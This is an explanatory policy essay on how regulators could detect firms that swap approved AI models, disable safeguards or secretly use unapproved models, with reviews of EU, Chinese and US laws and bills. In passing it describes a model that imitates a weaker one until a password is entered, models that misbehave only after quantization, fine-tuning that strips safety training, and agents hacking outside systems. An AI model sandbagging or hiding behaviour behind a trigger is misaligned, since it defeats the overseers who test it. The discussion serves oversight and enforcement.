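# Enforcing AI approval conditions after deployment: detecting swapped models, missing safeguards and secret internal use

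## What does conditional approval of an AI model mean, and how can a firm break the conditions?

Under approval regulation, a firm may not sell a product, and in some industries may not even develop it, until a regulator has accepted evidence that the product is safe. In the United States, drug companies submit trial results for new medicines to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and aircraft makers submit ground and flight test results for new designs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since 2023, some legislators, researchers and heads of AI companies have proposed something similar for the most capable AI models.

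Under a conditional approval, the regulator allows a firm to use one particular model for stated purposes, with stated safety measures running, and the firm must meet these conditions for as long as it uses the model. A firm that passed every test in March could drop a safety measure in June. Most of its work with the model happens on its own computers, where neither customers nor officials can watch, so the regulator needs a way to detect violations.

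Approval, unlike milder schemes, puts the burden of proof on the firm. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections that contained a poisonous ingredient of antifreeze, and over 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before sale. Cole Salvador retells this history in *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models. Anthropic has pitched a draft bill to Congress that puts the burden on the government instead. Officials would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a true approval regime, as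 Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, but Congress has not passed it.

### The model and the system around it

The AI models at issue are very long lists of numbers. During training, computers adjust these numbers until the model performs well, which takes months and a great many chips. The finished numbers, called weights, are stored in what amounts to a single computer file. Running the trained model to produce an answer is called inference. Salvador points out that getting the weights is as good as having trained the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. This matters for enforcement because a firm can copy the file, and the copy works exactly like the original.

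Customers usually have no direct access to a model's weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an API, an interface that carries requests to the firm's computers and returns the answers. Behind that interface, the firm may also run filters that screen requests and answers, keep logs, and use programs that look for suspicious accounts. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, count all of this as part of the AI system, along with the weights, code, data and underlying infrastructure.

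A firm could run exactly the approved weights with the filter switched off, and a check on the weights alone would not detect the change. Software around the model can also improve its performance without altering it. Salvador describes such "scaffolding", which can, for instance, put the same question to a model many times and submit only the best answer. An approval that covers only the weights therefore covers rather little of what a customer gets.

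### The process in *Certified Safe*

Salvador's proposal is based mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. It has five phases, and a firm needs the regulator's agreement to move from one to the next. Salvador calls each of these transition points a gate, following the FAA.

| Phase | What happens | What opens the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The firm plans a model and talks it over informally with the regulator | A report of how much computation training will use |
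| Before training | The firm files the design, a timeline, predictions of the model's abilities at intermediate points, safety measures and site security | A training authorization |
| Training | The regulator compares the growing model with the predictions; both sides draw up requirements and a test plan | Agreed requirements, an agreed plan and a final model |
| Compliance showing and finding | The firm runs the tests; the regulator repeats a sample of them and examines the firm's arguments | Approval to deploy, with its conditions |
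| Post-deployment | The firm uses the model; the regulator goes on testing and inspecting | (No further gate) |

The process would cover only projects that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, a level no known model had reached when Salvador wrote in August 2024.

The requirements are meant to be concrete enough to test. For example, FAA rules require emergency lighting to keep working for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the agency added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380 alone. Salvador wants requirements for AI models to be demonstrable in the same way, but expects early versions to rely on broader principles while regulators learn.

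Approval comes as two documents. The model deployment card lists the circumstances in which the firm may use the model, and any other use is illegal. The card can also require outside monitoring, emergency shutdown procedures, or security at the data centers that hold the model. The instructions for continued safety require the firm to test the model's abilities repeatedly with the newest techniques, report harmful incidents, and notify the regulator before any further training to fix a problem. Inspectors visit more often when the risk is higher. If they find a breach, the regulator may fine the firm, or suspend or revoke the approval.

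Salvador would not require firms to renew their approvals at regular intervals. This saves everyone much work in a fast-moving industry, but it leaves no set date when a firm must make its whole case again, so the regime relies more on inspections, tests and reports to detect breaches.

### Does approval suit AI at all?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, raise doubts about using approval regulation for AI, mainly because of a lack of data. Approval regulation, they write, developed in a "world of large samples and well-defined risks". A drug trial enrols thousands of patients, and more than a century of records shows how drugs tend to do harm. Regulators can also estimate the risk of a rocket launch, and Salvador notes that the FAA caps the expected number of casualties from a commercial launch at 0.0001.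 Nobody can calculate such a figure for an AI model. Carpenter and Ezell also worry that regulators will write standards around the harms they have already seen, that firms may falsify the test results used to decide on approval, and that there may be too many firms to supervise.

Salvador concedes much of this, counting the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements, and of showing that a model meets them, among the proposal's most serious problems. Salvador's reply to the concern about the number of firms is that training a leading model is too expensive for many companies to try. But Salvador also cites estimates that a model at the threshold, which cost over $150 million to train in 2024, would cost about $1 million by 2028. The regulator would then have to watch far more firms if the threshold stayed the same, while raising it could leave dangerous models below it. Two years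 later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether safety cases, meaning structured arguments that a system is safe enough, suit a technology that changes this fast.

Conditional approval also faces political objections. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepts that models able to find and exploit software flaws raise legitimate concerns, but thinks government approval before release is the wrong response. The Cato Institute (2026) expects that an AI counterpart of the FDA would punish companies out of political favor. This concern applies to enforcement because the conditions get their force from the agency's power to suspend an approval, which it could abuse by acting on thin evidence.

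Carpenter and Ezell's doubt about data matters less for enforcement than it might seem. It is very uncertain whether a filter and a year of logs would prevent a catastrophe, but whether the filter is running is a question of fact. Regulators could therefore be quite wrong about which conditions protect the public and still be able to tell whether a firm is keeping them. Unfortunately, even perfect enforcement would not protect the public if the conditions were badly chosen.

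### Northgate and three ways to break the rules

Take an invented firm, Northgate, with 100,000 AI chips, 2,000 engineers and annual revenue of $40 billion. A regulator has approved its model N-1 on four conditions:

1. Northgate serves customers only the version of N-1 that it filed with the regulator.
2. It filters all traffic for requests that could help someone make a biological weapon.
3. It keeps logs for 12 months.
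4. It does not use its newer model, N-2, for anything except evaluation.

Salvador names three breaches that would worry a regulator after approval, and each of them fits Northgate easily.

Northgate could neglect its safeguards. The filter uses computing power and sometimes blocks a legitimate biologist, so the firm has a reason to switch it off for some customers. Salvador gives the example of a firm that discovers its model would sell better without its safety training. Deleting logs early would also be neglect, and it would destroy some of the few records that could later reveal the other breaches.

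A firm could substitute another model, so that customers paying for N-1 got answers from N-2 or from a cheaper altered copy of N-1. The firm could then use the approval to hide the swap. Salvador notes that a firm might start the deception during testing, by using a model that imitates a weaker one until someone enters a password. The regulator therefore needs assurance that the model it watched in training, the model it tested and the model in service are the same.

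Northgate could also deploy N-2 secretly inside the company. Its engineers could use the model to write code, for example, while the firm tells the regulator that N-2 is still under evaluation. In Salvador's version, the firm copies a model for its engineers immediately after a training run that the regulator supervised.

Salvador grades the obstacles to approval regulation by how hard they are to overcome. A "shallow" problem is no real barrier, a "deep" one certainly needs much more work, and a "blurry" one could turn out either way. Salvador rates neglected safeguards as blurry. Inspections or statistical study of the model's behavior might catch them, but a model's answers vary at random, and checking many interlocking safety measures one by one is difficult. Model substitution and secret internal use get a single rating, deep. These ratings are one author's judgments from August 2024,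 based on a reading of the research and not on tests of the detection methods.

A firm with this much to lose may not take the risk. If all of Northgate's sales depended on N-1, each day of suspension would cost about $110 million. Carpenter and Ezell observe that even a profitable drug company behaves well in front of the FDA because its future income depends on the next approval. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with present AI regulation, where rich technology firms often budget for fines in advance. Salvador concludes that only extraordinary circumstances would tempt a firm to cheat, but adds that secret internal use is most tempting when immensely valuable AI seems close. A regime for dangerous models exists largely to deal with such circumstances.

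### Checking what a firm declares, and looking for what it does not

Salvador gives substitution and secret use the same rating, but they differ. When Northgate files N-1 and offers it to the public, it declares that the model behind its API is the one it filed and that all traffic passes through the filter it described. The regulator then has a service to examine and a declaration to compare it with. A swapped model or a missing safeguard is a mismatch between the service and the declaration. Reuel and colleagues likewise define verification as the ability to check claims about how AI systems were developed, how they behave, what they can do and how safe they are.

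Suppose Northgate sends one request in twenty to N-2, choosing at random, and inspectors have a test that always tells the two models apart. Each test request then has a 95 percent chance of reaching N-1 and revealing nothing. The chance that *n* requests all reveal nothing is 0.95^*n*, which falls below 5 percent at *n* = 59. Under these generous assumptions, 59 ordinary requests would probably expose the fraud.

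For the fourth condition, inspectors must check Northgate's claim that it makes no working use of N-2. Clean inspections cannot prove this claim, though one good piece of evidence could disprove it, because the use may be happening somewhere the inspectors have not looked. They cannot send test requests to a service that only employees can reach. They could examine chips, but they would need a complete list, including any that Northgate rents from other companies. If the engineers' use of N-2 occupied 500 chips, that would be half a percent of the chips Northgate owns.

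Finding N-2 running on one of those chips would not prove that Northgate broke the conditions either, because the regulator allows the company to evaluate the model. If an engineer asks N-2 to fix a bug in Northgate's billing software, the request could be a test of the model's programming ability or ordinary work, and the computation is the same in both cases. To tell which it was, inspectors would have to learn who made the request and what happened to the answer.

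Salvador is somewhat reassured that a firm must train an unapproved model before using it, and that large-scale training is hard to hide. This would help against a model the regulator had never heard of, but it does little about N-2, which the regulator already knows exists.

The two kinds of checking can overlap. If Northgate could recognize the inspectors' accounts, it could always give them N-1 and give everyone else N-2, much as Volkswagen's software cut its diesel cars' emissions only during laboratory tests. The 59 requests would then reveal nothing, and the inspectors would be looking for a second, undeclared service hidden behind the declared one.

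In one respect, though, secret internal use is harder to hide than the other breaches. A few people with the right access could reroute API traffic or disable a filter, but useful work with N-2 across the company would involve hundreds of engineers. Each of them would know which model was answering, and any of them might tell the regulator. Salvador therefore lists legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers (employees who report a breach) among the main defenses against secret internal use.

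## Which laws set conditions on AI models, and what can regulators demand to see?

As of December 2026, no American or European statute requires a firm to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model. Most of the laws in force require the largest developers to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. China comes closest to prior approval, because a chatbot for the public must go through a government filing process before launch. Congress is considering several bills that would give officials or private auditors more access, but has passed none.

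A safety plan differs from an approval condition mainly in who writes it. In Salvador's scheme, the regulator negotiates the requirements and can refuse permission. Under a publish-and-follow law, Northgate decides which safeguards to promise, subject to any legal minimum. It breaks the law if it fails to keep those promises or lies about them. If its plan never mentioned a biological weapons filter, switching the filter off might be legal.

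| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who checks, and what they can obtain | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | European Commission or its experts: documents, API access, source code | 3 percent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | State officials: published plans, incident reports, risk summaries | $1 million per violation |
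| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | State officials: published plans, incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 15, 2023 | Internet regulator: security assessment, details of training data and algorithms | Suspension of the service; fines, mostly under other laws |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Private auditors and licensed verifiers: records, staff, systems | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day and prison for defying an emergency order |
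| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, since split up | Licensed auditors: records, staff, systems | $1 million per violation per day |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, no vote yet | Energy Department: code, training data, weights | At least $1 million per day, with no maximum |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Registered outside evaluators | Court order halting the model |

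### Laws already on the books

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main American bills. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents, secure the model and keep technical documentation. Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

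Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through the API or by other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it order the provider to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Refusing access or supplying misleading information carries the same maximum fine as breaking the underlying rules, which would be $1.2 billion for Northgate, with its revenue of $40 billion.

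These are the strongest inspection powers in any Western law on general-purpose models, but they have limits. API access would show officials what a customer sees, not what is running behind the interface. "Other technical means" might cover weights, but the Act does not mention them, and these three articles do not mention entering a data center.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The measures call this a filing, but it works much like a license, because in practice the firm launches once officials have reviewed the service and accepted the filing. Under the accompanying technical requirements from 2024, testers draw at least 1,000 questions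 at random from a larger bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, so Chinese regulators check for rather different dangers from the ones that worry Salvador.

Chinese officials can also inspect a service after launch. The provider must explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works, and must give technical help. Officials can warn the operator of an unfiled service, order it to correct the problem, and suspend the service if it refuses. The 2022 rules that created the algorithm registry also set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000), though heavier penalties in China's cybersecurity and data laws may also apply. A large firm would lose far more from a suspension than from the registry fine.

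In the United States, the binding rules are state laws. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and regularly send that office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only the attorney general can sue. The law requires no outside audit and gives officials no power to inspect a model, so California mostly relies on what developers choose to report or employees reveal.

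New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar. It sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and requires reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois lawmakers passed a third such measure, SB 315, in May 2026 to increase transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

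### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. That draft would have required every frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

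The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety plan that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it does. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

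The auditor checks whether the firm kept to its plan. The verifier judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough, and reports at least every six months. Both have access to records, staff and systems, though the firm may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read sensitive material on its premises. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the verifier's reports at the same time as the firm, could obtain the supporting material, and could order an extra assessment at any time to check a finding. The bill gives officials no express right to enter a data center or copy the weights, so they would learn about Northgate mostly from inspectors it had hired.

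Letting companies select and pay their own auditors creates conflicts of interest, a problem accounting has long struggled with. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told a panel that lawmakers there are working out how to prevent such conflicts. The FRONTIER Act forbids auditors and developers to hold financial interests in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the industry. The Under Secretary would revoke a verifier's license if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct, so the threat of losing the license would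 have to be the main deterrent.

The standard that verifiers would apply is also vague. Under the bill, a firm's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as in Anthropic's draft. Nobody can reliably calculate either the benefits or the risk. According to Keith, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued at the same panel that lawmakers should first define what an audit measures. His criticism seems right to me for the verifier's job, but it applies less to the yearly audit, which compares what a firm did with what it wrote down.

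Breaking the reporting, planning or audit rules would cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A violation lasting a year would cost Northgate up to $365 million, about 0.9 percent of its revenue. The bill's list of punishable acts does not include ignoring a verifier's recommended fixes, although a developer must tell the verifier how it intends to respond to them, and lying about this to the government is a violation. The bill leaves the question of when a fix becomes mandatory to later regulations.

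In urgent cases, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order, without going to court first. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding. The firm could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

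An emergency order can also depend on whether particular safeguards are present. Commerce could therefore forbid Northgate to offer N-1 unless its biological weapons filter is running, in effect imposing an approval condition after release. But it could do so only if the model posed a present or impending catastrophic risk, which a missing filter would not always create.

The ordinary rules would cover only some of Northgate's four conditions. If the firm's plan promised the filter, switching it off would be a violation, and the auditor would have to report any material departure from the plan. Secretly serving N-2 to customers would also be illegal, because the firm must publish a report by the time it deploys a new model. But the bill does not require Northgate to file a copy of N-1 that inspectors could compare with the model in service, and its record-keeping rules cover audit reports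 and assessments, not logs of customer traffic. Using N-2 internally would be legal, though the firm would have to send Commerce regular summaries of the risks.

### Other federal proposals

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the government much more direct access. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. It would run classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to get around a model's safeguards, and give the developer a report on the risks.

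No developer could release a model without taking part in the program, but the bill does not let the department block a release over bad test results. A firm that handed over everything could launch the day after an alarming report. Unusually, the bill sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day but no maximum. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In the meantime, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including options for licensing and for continuous monitoring of AI hardware.

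Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because it imposes a duty to hand over information and fines for refusing, and expects it to turn into active regulation. That may be why supporters favor it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, after groups of AI agents had hacked into outside systems, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax.

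Anthropic's draft gives officials the least room to act. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models, and would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Commerce could then seek a court order, but only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary issues an order first and a court reviews it afterwards. Anthropic's approach better protects firms from a hasty or politically motivated shutdown, but it leaves the model running while the judge decides.

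Two other proposals come closer to full approval. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress sets up a federal safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Rep. Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards, which are two of the three breaches Northgate might commit.

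### State laws and the prospects in Congress

Much of the argument over the House bills has concerned preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets.

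Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft turned the minimum set by state law into a federal maximum (Roll Call, 2026). Supporters of the later FRONTIER Act prefer one set of rules to fifty. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the draft but praised the FRONTIER Act for its narrower preemption and strong audit provisions.

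Trahan has since moved toward the critics. On November 19 she released an outline that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

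Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take control in January. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced, and a new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. On the panel that Keith covered, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within 12 months, and the privacy advocate Alan Butler did not expect a bill to become law in that time. Even if the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one getting its license.

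## When does a changed model stop being the approved one?

Northgate may serve customers only the version of N-1 that it filed with the regulator. Read literally, this condition would stop the firm from correcting a typo in the instructions it gives the model, while a loose reading would allow almost anything Northgate chose to sell under the name N-1. Lawmakers have mostly left open how much a model can change before it needs new approval. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require a new report on a "substantially modified" model, but someone still has to decide which changes are substantial. Inspectors need a more exact rule for which differences between the filed model and the served one count as a breach.

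### What can change after approval

The most obvious change is to the weights. A firm can keep training a model after release, and each round produces a new set of weights. It can also store the same weights less precisely, which is called quantization. Rounding each weight from 16 bits, a common format, to 4 bits shrinks a model with a trillion weights from 2 terabytes to about 500 gigabytes. Northgate could then serve more customers on the same chips, but the model would lose some accuracy.

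Much of what customers notice comes from the software around the weights. The firm writes a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before each conversation, and chooses sampling settings, which control how often the model picks a less likely next word. It also connects tools such as web search, runs the filters, and may route some requests to another model. Northgate could change any of these in minutes without changing the weights.

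Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a short proof of how far the software that runs a language model can change its output. The model gives every next word a score, which the software turns into a probability. A firm can adjust each score before the software picks a word. Suppose the approved model gives "yes" a 90 percent chance and "no" a 10 percent chance. Lowering the score for "yes" by 0.59 and raising the score for "no" by 1.61 makes the two equally likely. In general, the adjustment is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the wanted probability to the original one. These adjustments can turn any set of probabilities into any other, provided the original model gives each wanted word some chance. Someone who sees only the answers therefore cannot tell whether the firm changed the weights or adjusted the scores.

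The proof shows that this is possible in theory, but Camargo ran no experiments. To copy another model exactly in this way, a firm would need that model's probabilities at every step, which normally means running it. Smaller changes, such as making a model favor one company's products, would take much less computation.

### Files, behavior or risk

Under the strictest standard, a model remains the approved one only if its files are identical to those the regulator approved. Officials could check this with a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if any part of a file does. The result would be hard to dispute, but it would be a poor measure of risk, since light retraining could alter every weight and leave the model just as safe. To catch changes such as a disabled filter, the regulator would also have to hash the filter, the prompts and the routing software, but then every small correction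 would count as a new product.

A regulator could instead ask whether the served model behaves like the approved one. Testers would put the same questions to both and compare the answers statistically. This standard allows harmless technical changes, and testers can apply it without seeing any files. But it works badly for rare behavior. For example, Salvador's model with a secret password would match the approved one on every ordinary question. The standard also counts improvements as departures, such as when a firm fixes a dangerous fault.

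The last option is to ask whether the risk has stayed the same. Product safety law in the European Union already works roughly like this. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that EU guidance treats a modified product as new if the change takes it outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Of the three standards, this is the closest to what a regulator cares about, but it is also the hardest to apply, because officials cannot measure risk directly and would have to rely on stand-ins such as test scores.

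The risk a model poses can also change when the model itself has not. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses one AI system to rate surgical patients' risk and another to warn nurses when a patient deteriorates. The maker of the rating system improves it with a routine update. The unchanged warning system may then perform worse because it was set up for the old ratings.

| Change to N-1 | Identical files | Similar behavior | Unchanged risk |
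|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision copy | Different model | Same model, if little accuracy is lost | Probably the same model, but someone has to test it |
| Disclosed fallback to a weaker model | Same model, if the approval covers both models and the routing software | Differs from N-1 alone on risky requests | Same model, probably safer |
| Weekly safety patch | Different model every week | Differs on the requests the patch targets | Same model, if the patch works |

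### A lower-precision copy

A rounded copy of N-1 can usually be considered the same model, but rounding can sometimes change a model's behavior in harmful ways. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved after rounding, for example by writing insecure code. A dishonest firm could submit the full-precision file for testing and serve the rounded one. The simplest protection is for the regulator to test the copy that customers will get, and to test each level of precision separately.

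### A disclosed fallback

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters to catch risky requests. Requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Vetted organizations got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the filters lifted, so a hash of the weights alone could not distinguish the public product from the restricted one.

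Customers who chose Fable 5 and got an answer from Opus 4.8 had, in a sense, received a substitute. But Anthropic had announced the arrangement, and it reported in its launch post that over 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback. On Anthropic's website and apps, a notice tells the user about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. API customers get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

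The fallbacks made the model hard to measure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores from Vals AI, a testing company, on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 got 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filters had blocked, and 56 percent when Vals AI counted each block as a failure. Both scores are correct, but the first describes Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback and the second describes Fable 5 without one, so an approval based on either score would have to state which system it covered.

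Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard. When the model detected requests about building advanced AI models, it gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers protested, and within a day or so Anthropic apologized and promised to make the limits visible.

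Behavioral tests would probably have missed them. Testers sending requests that resembled ordinary traffic would have needed about 10,000 to have a 95 percent chance of triggering the safeguard at least once, and they would still have had to recognize the weakened answer. Testers who had read the safety document could have asked about the right subject and needed far fewer requests.

Telling customers about a switch is separate from having the regulator's permission for it. A regulator might approve a limit that users cannot see, because visible limits help attackers find the boundaries. It might also object to a fallback model that every user knows about, if it had never tested that model. Another weakness of the risk standard is that it would allow a firm to secretly give customers a cheaper, weaker model, as long as that model was no more dangerous. Those customers would have been cheated,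 and the regulator would no longer know which model was running.

### A weekly safety patch

Requiring a deployed model to stay identical to the approved one can make the public less safe. Suppose Northgate retrains its biological weapons filter every week to block newly discovered ways around it. If each version needed an approval that took 30 days, four more patches would be ready before the regulator had cleared the first, and anyone who knew the trick blocked by the first patch could use it for a month.

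A patch can also loosen a safeguard. Fable 5 launched with a very broad biology filter that blocked many harmless health questions, and in August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests. But to an outsider, this change looks the same as a firm weakening a safeguard to please its customers. A regulator would need to know how many dangerous requests each version catches, because the number of blocked requests is not enough to judge the change.

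Small changes also add up. If each weekly patch made the filter catch 1 percent fewer dangerous requests than the previous version, no single patch would look alarming, but after 52 weeks the filter would catch only about 59 percent as many as the approved one. Inspectors should compare each version with the one the regulator approved, not just the previous week's.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score put it second on the public leaderboard. Meta's announcement mentioned that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which the company had tuned for conversation and which differed from the version people could download. Users soon noticed that the leaderboard version wrote longer, chattier answers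 full of emojis.

LMArena's operators responded that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected and should have made the customization clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed their rules, and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. Anyone with enough hardware could discover the difference by running the released weights and comparing the answers, without inspecting Meta's computers. Northgate does not publish its weights, so only a regulator with a reference copy could make the same comparison.

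Meta broke no approval conditions because none existed, and a popularity score is very different from a safety test. But a firm could use the same trick under an approval regime if it could submit one variant for testing and sell another under the same name.

### What the law counts as a modification

The EU's AI Act has a test of "substantial modification", but it applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to Schnurr's paper, written for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in its original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. The system then needs a new assessment. If a customer makes the change, the customer takes on the provider's duties.

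Schnurr suggests that official guidance should sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the software around it, the safeguards or the human oversight arrangements. Reconfiguring a filter would fall into one of these categories. As of June 2026, the European Commission was still working on its guidance, and the high-risk rules will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

The European Commission (2025) defines sameness much more broadly for general-purpose models like N-1. Its guidelines say a model's life begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the main round of training on vast amounts of data. They treat anything the provider does to the model after that, before or after release, as part of the same model's life. A lower-precision N-1 would still be N-1, and N-2 would apparently be N-1 as well if Northgate had made it by training N-1 further.

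This makes sense for the AI Act, which requires the provider to keep assessing risks for as long as the model is in use. But it would be a bad rule for approvals, because a firm could use one approval to cover years of improvements.

The Commission treats outside firms differently. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If N-1 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a customer could use up to 10^26 to modify it and stay within that indicator. The main American bills use the same figure as their threshold for regulating a model. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently use more than a third of the original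 computation.

Computation is a reasonable proxy for how much a model has learned, but a poor one for whether it is still safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. A rule based on a third of the original computation would miss a change that small.

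California's test depends even more on the firm. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to Mayer Brown (2025). SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to explain in its safety plan how it decides when a modification is big enough to report, so Northgate would choose its own threshold.

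### Approving changes in advance

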